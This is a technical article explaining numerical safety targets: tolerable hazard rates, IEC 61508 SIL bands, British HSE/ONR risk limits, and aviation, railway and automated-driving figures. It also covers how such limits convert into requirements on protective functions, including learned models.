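# Tolerable Hazard Rates and Probability Targets for Safety-Critical Functions, and Why Learned Models Are Hard to Hold to Them

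## What a numerical safety target measures

A numerical safety target is a limit on how often a dangerous event may happen, expressed as a frequency or a probability. Regulators and engineers set such limits for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, railways, aircraft and road vehicles, where no affordable design removes all danger and somebody has to decide how much may remain. Engineers use the limit for the whole plant or vehicle to work out how reliable each protective function must be, and the function's supplier must then provide evidence that it is that reliable. The method was developed for valves, relays and conventional electronics, and it is much harder to apply to a learned model, such as a neural network that detects obstacles on a railway line.

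A protection function detects that something has gone wrong and acts to prevent an accident, for instance by shutting down a reactor. A specification that gives a primary protection function a target of 10^-6 per year, or once in a million years, is incomplete unless it names the event that the target limits. That event could be the death of a particular person, an accident that the protection did not prevent, or a dangerous failure of the protection function itself, whether or not an accident follows.

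*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists limits of all three kinds: a UK target of 10^-6 deaths per year for workers in large industrial plants, which is a policy judgement about tolerable risk; a UK limit of 10^-7 per year on reactor failures that could kill more than 100 people; and a limit of 10^-9 per flight hour on the failure of a key aircraft component. Comparing only the exponents reveals very little, because the limits count different events, and the first two are per year while the third is per flight hour.

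### Hazards, accidents and risk

An accident is an event that causes harm, and a hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the EU law on assessing railway risks, defines a hazard in nearly the same words. Majzik's *Safety-Critical Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, uses a level crossing as an example. The hazard is a car on the rails while a train approaches, and the accident is the collision. Many such hazards end without a collision because the driver gets clear or the train stops in time.

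Risk combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is, but definitions differ in which events they count. The Commission's definition uses the frequency of accidents and incidents that cause harm, while Majzik's uses the frequency of the hazard. If trains hit one in ten of the cars caught on a crossing, the hazard frequency is ten times the accident frequency.

Railway engineers usually set their limit on the hazard. The tolerable hazard rate, or THR, is the highest frequency, normally per hour, at which a hazard may occur while the resulting risk stays tolerable. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, the hazard is that the detector reports "no obstacle" when an obstacle is present, and the THR is 10^-7 per hour, or about once in 1,100 years of continuous running. Because the limit applies to the false report, counting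 collisions would not show whether the detector meets it. The technical report *Railway applications* lays down a procedure in which the railway authority specifies tolerable rates for hazards and the supplier then apportions those rates to functions.

### Functions that wait and functions that work all the time

Some protective functions do nothing until a fault occurs. *Safety systems* (2024), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, compares them to the net under a tightrope walker, which could be removed without changing the walk. A demand is an event that requires such a function to act. Engineers measure the function's reliability by its probability of failure on demand (pfd).

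Other functions work continuously. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives speed control on machinery, burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire flight controls as examples. A dangerous failure of such a function creates a hazard even if nothing else has failed, so the natural measure is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour or per year. One plant often has both kinds of function. For example, when a furnace's burner control fails, the failure is a demand on any function designed to cut off the fuel.

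IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, puts a function that acts on demand more than once a year in the same category as one that operates continuously, according to *Concepts and Requirements*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. When demands are that frequent, the next one will probably arrive before anybody has found a fault in the function and made the plant safe.

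For both categories the standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each SIL specifies a range of required reliability for a defined safety function and a set of development methods, which become more rigorous up to SIL 4, the strictest. The limits below are from the standard, as reported by Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company. The last column is a conversion at 8,760 hours per year.

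| SIL | On demand, at most once a year: average pfd | More frequent demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as average years between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 11,400 to 114,000 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 114 to 1,140 |
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 11 to 114 |

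Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. A pfd has no unit of time, so converting the second column to the third requires knowing how often demands arrive and how often technicians test the function.

The width of the bands explains some apparent contradictions between sources. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), from the train manufacturer Alstom, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, whereas Majzik's slides give more than 11,000 years. These figures correspond to opposite edges of the same band. Majzik also gives a more useful equivalent for the looser edge, which is one dangerous failure among 750 devices that each serve for 15 years.

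### One figure, three requirements

Suppose first that 10^-6 per year limits the dangerous failures of the protection function itself. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives about 1.1 × 10^-10 per hour. That is roughly nine times lower than the bottom of the SIL 4 band, so no band in the table covers it. ONR's guide rounds the year to 10,000 hours, which gives 10^-10 per hour and leads to the same conclusion. The guide's strictest class for continuously acting systems runs from 10^-3 down to 10^-5 dangerous failures per year, so the target is also ten times stricter than the lowest rate in that class.

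The Commission's railway regulation states its frequencies per operating hour, and few trains run every hour of the year, so a yearly target has to be divided by the hours in service rather than by all the hours in a year. For equipment in service 4,000 hours a year, 10^-6 per year is 2.5 × 10^-10 per operating hour.

Now suppose that the figure limits the accident after the protection has acted. For brief demands, the NTNU notes give the frequency of hazardous events as a product:

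frequency of hazardous events = pfd × frequency of demands

If demands occur once in a hundred years, and every demand that the protection misses ends in the accident, then 10^-6 = pfd × 10^-2, and the required pfd is 10^-4. This value is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, a strict requirement but an ordinary one in the industries that use these standards. One of Majzik's exercises gives the same value for 20 machines with rotating blades, each cleaned 500 times, if the motor may fail to stop only once in all those cleanings when the operator lifts the cover.

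A pfd of 10^-4 permits far more failures of the function than the first interpretation does. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate and a thorough yearly test finds and repairs them all, the chance that a fault is present rises from zero just after one test until the next, and its average is half the yearly fault rate. An average of 10^-4 therefore permits 2 × 10^-4 dangerous faults per year, or one in 5,000 years. The first interpretation permits one in a million years, which is 200 times stricter, yet the specification contains the same "10^-6 per year" under both interpretations.

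The result depends heavily on the demand frequency. With one demand a year, the pfd would have to be 10^-6, which is again beyond SIL 4. A designer therefore has a reason to keep the demand count low, and ONR warns its inspectors about one way of doing so. Suppose ten different faults each occur once in a thousand years and all call on the same function. An engineer who tests each fault separately against the 10^-6 limit will conclude that a pfd of 10^-3 is enough. But together the ten faults would then cause accidents at 10^-5 per year, ten times the limit. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and expects the frequencies of all faults that require the same protection to be added together.

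If the figure limits a person's risk of death, the requirement on the function is looser still, at least when no other hazard counts against the same limit. An accident that would kill the person one time in ten could then be allowed once in 100,000 years. In practice, people live and work near more than one hazard, so each can be given only part of the limit.

"Primary" distinguishes this system from the second, separate protection system that some plants have behind it. An answer to Parliament in Hansard (1989) says that the Sizewell B reactor was planned to have a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers to protect against "the less unlikely faults". For the more frequent faults, an accident requires both systems to fail, so the primary system can have a higher pfd than it would need alone, provided that the two do not fail together.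 Only the primary system protects against the rarest faults. The pfd of 10^-4 above assumes that the primary system is the only protection.

Railway law makes a similar distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* sets its design targets for failures that can lead "directly" to an accident, meaning without any additional failure. If other barriers could prevent the accident, it permits a less demanding target, provided the applicant can demonstrate the same level of safety.

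### Random and systematic failure

The calculation with yearly tests assumed a constant fault rate. That assumption suits random failures, which have physical causes such as wear or corrosion. One valve may stick while a similar one keeps working, but engineers can estimate the rate from the records of many such valves.

A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it do. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, describes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Software carried over from Ariane 4 tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had already stopped for the same reason, one 72-millisecond data cycle earlier. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the start of the flight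 sequence, although nothing had worn out. Engineers use the term common cause failure for an event in which one shared cause disables several supposedly separate channels.

A faulty program fails at some frequency in service, because the conditions that trigger the fault occur at some frequency. Carrone's conclusion that probabilistic methods are "not valid" for analysing systematic faults is therefore a little too strong. According to Majzik's slides, whether a software fault becomes active depends on the operational profile, the relative frequency with which a system receives each kind of input in use. But catalogues of component failure rates don't contain this failure frequency, because it is specific to one program in one pattern of use and can change when the use changes, even if the program stays the same.

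Standards therefore treat the two kinds of failure differently. For random failures, engineers calculate a rate from component data and compare it with the target. For systematic failures, the 2015 railway regulation requires safety and quality processes "commensurate" with the numerical target, such as prescribed methods of design, review and testing. Calling software "SIL 4" usually means that its developers followed the methods for that level, not that anyone has observed fewer than one dangerous failure in 10^8 hours.

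### Targets, estimates and test errors

A target is a decision about what is acceptable. Whether a system meets it depends on the system's true failure rate, which nobody can observe directly. Testers can only estimate that rate, and an estimate from limited evidence can be wrong by chance. For example, a function that fails one time in ten on average has about a 35% chance of acting correctly in all ten demands of a test, which would give it an observed failure rate of zero.

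The confidence level expresses this uncertainty. When a supplier claims with 99% confidence that a pfd is below 10^-4, it means that a system with a worse pfd would have passed the supplier's test at most 1% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 99% chance of meeting the target, because that chance also depends on what there was reason to believe before the test. According to the NTNU notes, IEC 61508 requires designers who use extensive field data to justify a system's structure to determine confidence levels for the failure rates, not just single values.

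Developers train a learned model on example data instead of writing its behaviour out as rules. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, contrasts this with conventional software for automatic braking, where the designer decides in advance how the vehicle responds to each radar and speed reading. Nobody makes those decisions explicitly for a trained model. The model's test error is the share of wrong answers on examples withheld from training, so it estimates the average error per input for the population those examples represent. It has no unit of time, and it usually counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally.

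## How a tolerable level of risk is chosen

Testing a system cannot settle how much danger people should have to accept, so regulators have looked for a reference outside the system, such as the risks that workers in dangerous jobs already run, the death rate of children, the safety record of an older railway, or the past crash rate of airliners. Much of the difference between the resulting figures comes from the choice of reference, and much of the rest from what each figure measures.

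### The British limits and ALARP

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, developed its approach for nuclear power stations and extended it to other work activities in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE sorts a person's yearly risk of death into three regions, whose boundaries also appear in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). A risk above 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable for either. Risks between these limits are tolerable only under certain conditions.

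"Tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". Haugen and Rausand explain in their lecture slides, *Risk Assessment*, that people who tolerate a risk keep it under review and reduce it when they can, whereas people who accept a risk are prepared to take it much as it is. The difference matters for the worker limit of 1 in 1,000 per year, because someone who spent a 40-year career exactly at that limit would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. HSE intended the limit as a ceiling for the most exposed groups, not as a normal working condition. It set the public limit ten times lower because industry imposes that risk on people in the wider interest of society.

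In the tolerable region, a company must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The word "grossly" means that the company may have to spend more than the benefit is worth. Suppose a plant could have an accident that would kill one nearby resident, and a new valve would cut the frequency from 10^-4 to 10^-5 per year for 30 years. The valve would prevent 0.0027 deaths on average. At 25 million kroner per prevented death, the value that Haugen and Rausand report for Norwegian transport, this benefit is worth 67,500 kroner. They also report that HSE calls for multiplying the benefit by 10 when a risk is close to the upper limit. With that factor, the company would have to fit the valve at any price up to 675,000 kroner.

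The same calculation shows why regulators stop pressing for risk reductions at about 1 in a million per year. If the valve cut the frequency from 10^-6 to 10^-7 per year, the benefit would be worth 675 kroner before any multiplication, and almost no engineering work costs so little. Further reduction can still be worthwhile if the accident could kill many people, because the benefit grows with the number of expected deaths avoided.

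The slides describe the broadly acceptable region as one where no further measures are considered necessary. This simplifies British law. ONR explains that the legal duty applies at every level of risk, even below 1 in a million, where the regulator stops pressing for further measures. ONR also does not let a company rest its whole ALARP argument on cost-benefit analysis, or use it to justify falling short of established good practice. In ONR's experience, plants that follow good engineering and operating practice generally have risks that are at least tolerable, so the numbers serve more as a check on the design than as its starting point.

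### Two levels for nuclear plants

ONR turns HSE's regions into pairs of figures for its inspectors. The basic safety level (BSL) marks the top of the tolerable region, and ONR is likely to consider formal enforcement if a plant's risk is above it. The basic safety objective (BSO) is a benchmark for modern plants, and inspectors need not press for further improvement if the risk is below it. The main pairs for accidents in the 2014 principles are as follows.

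| What the figure limits | BSL, per year | BSO, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site, from all accidents at the site | 10^-4 | 10^-6 |
| Any single accident that could give someone on the site more than 2,000 millisieverts | 10^-4 | 10^-6 |
| All accidents at one facility that could give someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts | 10^-4 | 10^-6 |
| All accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 10^-5 | 10^-7 |

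A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose. Smaller doses have looser limits, which rise tenfold for each tenfold reduction in dose.

ONR derived the 10^-4 for a worker's death from HSE's ceiling of 10^-3 per year. The legal dose limit for radiation workers is 20 millisieverts a year, and ONR takes the risk of death to be 4% per 1,000 millisieverts, so a worker at the limit runs a risk of 8 × 10^-4 per year from normal operation alone. Subtracting this from the ceiling leaves 2 × 10^-4 for accidents, which ONR halved to allow for the difficulty of estimating a worker's risk.

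ONR did not make the same subtraction for the public. The legal dose limit of 1 millisievert corresponds to a risk of 5 × 10^-5 per year, and adding an accident risk of 10^-4 gives 1.5 × 10^-4, which is above HSE's public limit. ONR accepts this because the same person is very unlikely to face both risks at their maximum. It calls the match between the worker and public figures "purely coincidental".

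The limits on doses outside the site can be reconstructed in a similar way. If a facility just met the BSL in every dose band, a person's annual risk of death would be 5 × 10^-5 from each of the four lower bands and 10^-4 from the highest, where ONR treats death as certain, for a total of 3 × 10^-4. But wind direction varies, and after allowing for weather ONR puts the risk to a person just outside the site at 1 to 2 × 10^-5.

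A regulator can loosen a risk limit without changing the number by changing what the limit applies to. ONR originally meant its limits for on-site doses to apply to all accidents at a facility combined. It later judged this unduly onerous, almost ten times stricter than its other guidance, and applied the same numbers to each accident separately.

The accident's limit of 10^-6 per year could have come from these pairs. If the accident could give one worker more than 2,000 millisieverts, the BSO is 10^-6 per year and the BSL is 10^-4. With one demand every hundred years and no other protection, meeting the BSO requires a pfd of 10^-4, while meeting the BSL requires only 10^-2. ONR considers its BSOs generally inappropriate as design targets, because they mark where further effort by the regulator stops being worthwhile, and the company must still ask whether it could reasonably reduce the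 risk further. If the same accident could kill 100 people, 10^-6 would fall between the two levels in the last row, and inspectors would expect an argument that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

Secondary sources can easily omit the distinction between the two levels. Goldman and Tsotsos, for example, list British figures of 10^-6 for a worker's death and 10^-7 for a reactor accident with more than 100 deaths, both of which match the stricter level. The upper limits are 10^-3 for a worker's death from all causes at work and 10^-5 for such a reactor accident.

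ONR also warns its inspectors against arguments over whether a company can refine its data to bring an estimate just under a target, because such a small change "does not make an unsafe situation safe, or a safe one unsafe".

### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk does not control how deaths are grouped. If a million people each run a 10^-6 risk of death per year, one of them will die each year on average. That average could come from one death every year, or from one accident every thousand years that kills a thousand people. Governments usually regard the large accident as worse, and the risk of many deaths in one event is called societal risk.

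Analysts plot societal risk as an F-N curve, which gives the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. For example, a plant might have one possible accident that kills 10 people and occurs once in 1,000 years, and another that kills 100 and occurs once in 100,000 years. At N = 10 both accidents count, so F is 1.01 × 10^-3. At N = 50 only the larger one counts, so F falls to 10^-5. A regulator can draw a limiting line on the same chart and require the plant's curve to stay below it.

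The slope of the line reflects how much worse one large accident is considered than several smaller ones with the same total deaths. If an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, 100 deaths in one accident count about the same as 100 deaths across ten accidents. The Netherlands has used a steeper line, on which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

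HSE set a single point instead of a whole line. Its criterion, quoted by Haugen and Rausand, is that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. Extending that point along the gentler slope gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for 100 deaths. ONR's BSL for nuclear sites is ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000 per year.

The two figures cover different deaths, though. ONR took its figure from the 1990 Barnes report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station. ONR expects most of the deaths to be cancers caused by very low radiation doses across a very large population, and its calculation covers only the UK population over the 100 years after the accident. ONR had previously limited releases of two radioactive substances, but it could not find a satisfactory way to relate releases to deaths, or to set equivalent limits for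 sites where other substances mattered more.

### The British revision of 2026

ONR is replacing the 2014 principles. Its *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) closed on 18 September, and it aims to publish the final edition in December. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps HSE's boundaries and every accident figure in the table above. It merges the targets for a death on the site and a death off it, which already had the same values. It also renames the BSO the "regulatory focus level", to make clearer that the figure is a guide for inspectors and not a goal for companies.

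ONR's (2026) consultation document relaxes four dose levels. The lower level for a person outside the site in normal operation rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, and the one for employees who do not work with radiation rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The corresponding levels for doses that remain after safety systems have dealt with a fault rise from 0.1 to 0.5 on the site and from 0.01 to 0.1 outside it.

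ONR gives practical reasons for the changes, including how accurately such small doses can be measured. But the new values fit less well with HSE's boundary. At the risk of 5% per 1,000 millisieverts that ONR used in 2014, 0.02 millisieverts corresponds to a yearly risk of 10^-6, and 0.1 millisieverts to 5 × 10^-6. The draft nevertheless defines the regulatory focus level as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, which it still puts at 10^-6.

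The accident figures may also change, because the government has reopened the question of who should set them. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed nuclear regulation for the government, reported that many of the people it consulted wanted a re-evaluation of how regulators apply ALARP. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Taskforce later recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk.

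The government responded in March 2026 by promising an independent panel to review how the nuclear sector interprets HSE's framework. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, gives June 2026 as the panel's deadline and adds that ministers plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. On 30 September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late, according to an analysis by the Centre for British Progress. ONR intends to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings.

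### Children, existing railways and everyday accidents

German transport engineers have used minimum endogenous mortality as a reference for tolerable risk. As Haugen and Rausand describe it, the method starts from the rate of deaths caused by technology in a broad sense, including work, machines, transport and sport. In developed countries this rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, for which the method uses a value of 2 × 10^-4 per person per year. A new transport system must not increase that rate significantly, and the largest permitted increase is 10^-5 per person per year.

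The permitted increase of 10^-5 is one-twentieth of the reference risk, so twenty new systems that each added the full amount would double the risk to a child who used them all. Basing the reference on children makes the criterion strict, since 10^-5 is a much smaller share of most adults' risk. But the published reference is fixed, so if childhood becomes safer, 10^-5 becomes a larger share of children's actual risk, and the criterion becomes less strict than its reasoning suggests.

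France sets the tolerable level of risk by comparison with existing systems. Under the criterion *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), the total risk of a new guided transport system must be no higher than that of an equivalent existing one. If a metro line has one passenger death per 100 million journeys, its successor may not exceed that rate. Each improvement becomes the reference for the next system, so the standard can tighten over time without anyone choosing a new figure. The method requires a comparable existing system, which some new technologies don't have.

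The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its two numerical safety objectives, in a 1986 policy statement, as proportions of the risks people already face. For an average person living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents. For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the first limit is about 5 × 10^-7 per year. About 2 in 1,000 die of cancer each year, so the second is about 2 × 10^-6 per year.

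These values are closer to ONR's BSOs than to its BSLs, as one would expect of goals. Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, population and evacuation, so NRC staff often use simpler stand-ins, chiefly a core damage frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year and a large early release frequency of 10^-5. Because the goals are set as a proportion of other risks, the permitted risk from reactors rises if more Americans die in road crashes.

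The US is also reviewing its approach to radiation risk. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reconsider its "as low as reasonably achievable" standard and the assumption behind it, that every additional dose adds risk in proportion to its size. The order set a November 2026 deadline for final rules. A lower estimate of the harm from small doses would make the cancer objective easier to meet without any change to a reactor.

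### Aviation's 10^-9 and other hourly figures

The best-known figure in the field is aviation's limit of 10^-9 per flight hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the origin of this limit in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so they set a limit of 10^-7 per flight hour for all system failures together.

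That total was awkward to use, because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed every system on board. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them:

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The guidance calls its figure of a hundred catastrophic conditions arbitrary. The figure matters because a design with a thousand such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have system-caused accidents at 10^-6 per flight hour, as often as the historical record showed for all causes. In practice many conditions are far rarer than the limit, and a separate rule requires that no single failure be catastrophic, whatever its probability. The 10^-9 limit applies to each catastrophic condition, which may require several components to fail, although short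 accounts often describe it as a limit on the failure of a component.

European railway law also uses a figure of 10^-9. The 2015 regulation sets this as the design target, in failures per operating hour, for a function whose failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes several deaths. The target is 10^-7 if the accident would typically affect very few people and cause at least one death. Once a supplier shows that a function meets its target, the law requires no further reduction of that risk. Both targets apply to individual functions of electronic and similar technical systems, and the regulation forbids using them as overall targets for a country's railways. A train with ten functions in the stricter category could therefore have a total dangerous failure rate of 10^-8 per hour and still comply.

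For automated driving, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 suggests 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation as a criterion for bringing a vehicle to market. The Commission based this indicative figure on current EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The railway target is also 10^-7, but it applies to failures of one function, some of which may harm nobody, whereas the road figure covers deaths from every cause connected with the automated system.

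### Objections to the figures

Nearly all of these references are based on risks people have tolerated, which does not show that they were right to tolerate them. The aviation figure is based on the accident rate of an earlier generation of aircraft. The road figure is based on a total that includes crashes by drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so an automated vehicle could match it while driving worse than a sober, attentive person.

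Defenders can answer that a historical record is public and can be checked, and that regulators can require better performance than the record shows. The EU regulation also directs manufacturers to data on vehicles driven competently and carefully, and ALARP requires improvement below any fixed limit. A reference can also follow changes in practice. ONR lowered several of its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the nuclear industry had fallen by more than a factor of three between 1992 and 2004, although estimates of the harm per dose had hardly changed. The increases in the 2026 draft show that objectives can also be raised.

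Another objection is that a criterion such as "globally at least as good" is based only on total risk, regardless of who bears it. Suppose human drivers in a city kill ten vehicle occupants and ten pedestrians a year, and automated vehicles would kill two occupants and thirteen pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a quarter, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 30%. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a legal scholar, argue for this reason that a favourable net risk is not enough to make an automated vehicle acceptably safe. They want developers to consider separately whether risk has shifted to vulnerable people and whether the vehicle drives in ways that would count as negligent in a human driver.

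Limits on individual risk answer part of this objection. ONR's off-site target protects the hypothetical person most at risk, so a safer average elsewhere cannot compensate for a dangerous spot near the site boundary. This works for a fixed site with identifiable neighbours, but it is harder on roads, where the same pedestrian meets thousands of vehicles from different manufacturers and no single manufacturer controls that person's total risk. Individual risk limits also do not address negligence, because a vehicle can run a red light without pushing anyone's yearly risk over a limit.

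Like averaging over people, averaging over time can hide high risks. If a plant ran at a hundred times its normal risk for three days of maintenance, its total risk for the year would be less than twice the normal amount. ONR therefore does not accept averaging over a longer period, or the shortness of the dangerous period, as sufficient justification by itself. It expects a separate demonstration that the risk during those days is ALARP.

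A rate per hour that seems low for one car can also mean many deaths across a fleet. At 10^-7 fatalities per hour, a car that drives 1,000 hours a year for ten years has about a 0.1% chance of killing someone, but a million such cars would kill about 100 people a year. Researchers at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, have proposed "no fleet incidents" as a criterion instead. Suppose a manufacturer wants a 95% chance that its million cars complete all ten years without a death. They would drive 10^10 hours in total, so the rate would have to be about 5 × 10^-12 per hour. That is 20,000 times stricter than the EU's figure and would be even harder to demonstrate by driving.

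Keeping the automated cars off the road until they reach a rate of 5 × 10^-12 would lead to about 200 more deaths a year if human drivers would have killed 300 people a year in the same service. The required rate also depends on how the cars are grouped into fleets. Ten manufacturers with 100,000 cars each could all meet the 95% criterion at a rate ten times higher, but the chance of at least one death among them would be about 40%.

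The fleet view is more persuasive for systematic failures, because a million cars with the same software share the same faults. If one car fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair, the rest will probably fail in the same conditions. A manufacturer that counted the first such death against an allowance of 100 a year, and left the software unchanged, would be treating a repeatable defect as a random failure.

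## From tolerable risk to a tolerable hazard rate

To design a protection function from a limit on a worker's yearly risk of death, an engineer also has to know how many hazards share that limit, how often the worker is near each one, and how often each one ends in a death. With those figures, the engineer can turn the limit into a tolerable hazard rate, and the hazard rate into a requirement on the function.

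### The conversion formula

A person's yearly risk from one hazard is the rate at which the hazard occurs, multiplied by three probabilities: that the person is there, that the hazard then becomes an accident, and that the accident kills the person. Setting this product equal to the tolerable risk and solving for the rate gives:

tolerable hazard rate = tolerable risk of death from this hazard ÷ (exposure × chance that the hazard becomes an accident × chance of death in the accident)

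The tolerable risk in this formula is only a share of the person's yearly limit, because the rest is reserved for other hazards. If the risk is per year, the resulting rate is also per year.

Exposure is the chance that the person is within reach of the hazard when it occurs or while it lasts. Analysts usually estimate it from rotas and observations of where people work. A technician who spends 4 of the week's 168 hours beside a machine has an exposure of about 0.02 to a hazard that lasts a few seconds. If the hazard can persist unnoticed for a week, the same technician will almost certainly encounter it, so the exposure is close to 1.

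The chance that a hazard becomes an accident depends on whatever could still prevent it, such as another barrier or a quick reaction. Analysts estimate this chance from incident records where the hazard is common enough to count, and otherwise rely on judgement. They estimate the chance of death from records of similar accidents, or from physical quantities such as a voltage or a radiation dose. Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. If half the people in danger jump clear, the analyst can include that in either the chance of an accident or the chance of death, but including it in both would make the tolerable rate twice as high as it should be.

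These factors can change a requirement a great deal. For a tolerable risk of 10^-6 per year and a machine that runs all year, setting all three probabilities to 1 gives the tolerable hazard rate calculated earlier, 1.1 × 10^-10 per hour. If the worker is present 10% of the time, one hazard in five becomes an accident and half the accidents are fatal, the rate rises a hundredfold to 1.1 × 10^-8 per hour, which is in SIL 3. But if each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27, which is more than the factor of 10 that a SIL band spans.

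### Sharing the limit and deriving the pfd

The running example's accident limit of 10^-6 per year can be derived from a worker's overall limit for accidents at work. Suppose that overall limit is 10^-5 per year and the worker faces ten comparable hazards. Dividing it equally among them gives each hazard a limit of 10^-6 per year.

A limit of 10^-5 is realistic. The European Spallation Source (ESS), a research facility in Sweden that produces neutrons with a particle accelerator, describes a common way to derive it in its *IEC61508 Overall Safety Requirements and their Allocation Document for PSS0* (2018). Analysts start from the British ceiling of 10^-3 for workers, divide by ten because the data are inaccurate, and divide by ten again to leave room for the risk from slips, trips and falls.

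Equal shares are convenient but not necessary. If one hazard is hard to reduce, an engineer could give it half the limit, leaving about 5.6 × 10^-7 for each of the other nine. The shares must add up to no more than the limit, so an engineer who introduces an eleventh hazard has to take its share from the others. Only hazards that threaten the same person share a limit, so ten machines in ten halls, each with its own operator, do not have to divide one limit among them.

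Many analysts divide the risk limit by ten instead of counting the hazards each person faces. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry generally accepts this rule, on the assumption that about ten similar major accidents could affect the same person. They call it "very generic". The rule makes each requirement more than three times too strict for a worker who faces three such hazards, and lets the total risk reach three times the limit for a worker who faces thirty.

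In the running example, assume that the worker is always present and that every demand the protection misses causes an accident that kills the worker. All three probabilities are then 1, and the accident may happen at most 10^-6 times a year. The previous sections assumed one demand in a hundred years. With one demand in ten years, the calculation is:

required pfd = 10^-6 per year ÷ 0.1 demands per year = 10^-5

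The required pfd of 10^-5 is the strictest value in the SIL 4 band. If the accident kills the worker only one time in ten, it can be allowed to happen 10^-5 times a year, and the required pfd relaxes tenfold to 10^-4, the strictest value in SIL 3. The function and the worker's risk limit are the same in both cases, so the one-level difference comes from the estimate of how often the accident is fatal.

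### Demand, exposure and avoidability

The word "demand" covers several kinds of event that occur at different rates. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report on the logic behind SIL calculations, distinguishes three. A demand is any event that makes the function act. An initiating event is a situation that would cause some damage or harm without the function. A safety demand is a situation that would cause harm of a specified severity without the function.

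A trip that stops the flow into a fuel tank at a set level might act 20 times in 40 years. If an operator is already about to close the valve on 10 of those occasions, only the other 10 are initiating events, which would lead to a spill without the trip. If one spill in ten would ignite and kill somebody, there is one safety demand in 40 years. An analyst who treated all 20 demands as potential deaths would calculate a requirement 20 times too strict. One who started from the single safety demand and then multiplied by the chance of a fatal fire would count that chance twice and make the requirement ten times too loose.

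IEC defines exposure in terms of a hazard zone, the space in or around the machine where people could come into contact with the hazard. It uses two probabilities to assess whether people escape harm. Avoidability is the probability that people who might be exposed get out of the way during the event, and vulnerability is the probability that those who remain exposed suffer harm of the specified severity. If half the people near a leak can get away, and a fifth of those who cannot would die, the chance of death is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the value in the second version of the running example.

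In this method, the analyst assigns the accident to a severity class, such as "minor injury" or "reversible injury", rather than giving severity a number. Each class has its own tolerable limit, and the probabilities refer to harm of that class.

The analyst first treats the function as facing frequent demands, and calculates the permitted rate of dangerous failures without using the rate of initiating events. This works because, when demands are frequent, one soon follows any failure. If a function fails dangerously once in 10,000 years and faces a thousand demands a year, a demand will usually arrive within hours of the failure, and doubling the number of demands would hardly change the number of accidents. The analyst uses the demand rates and the feasibility of regular tests only at the end, to decide whether a probability of failure on demand would suit the function better.

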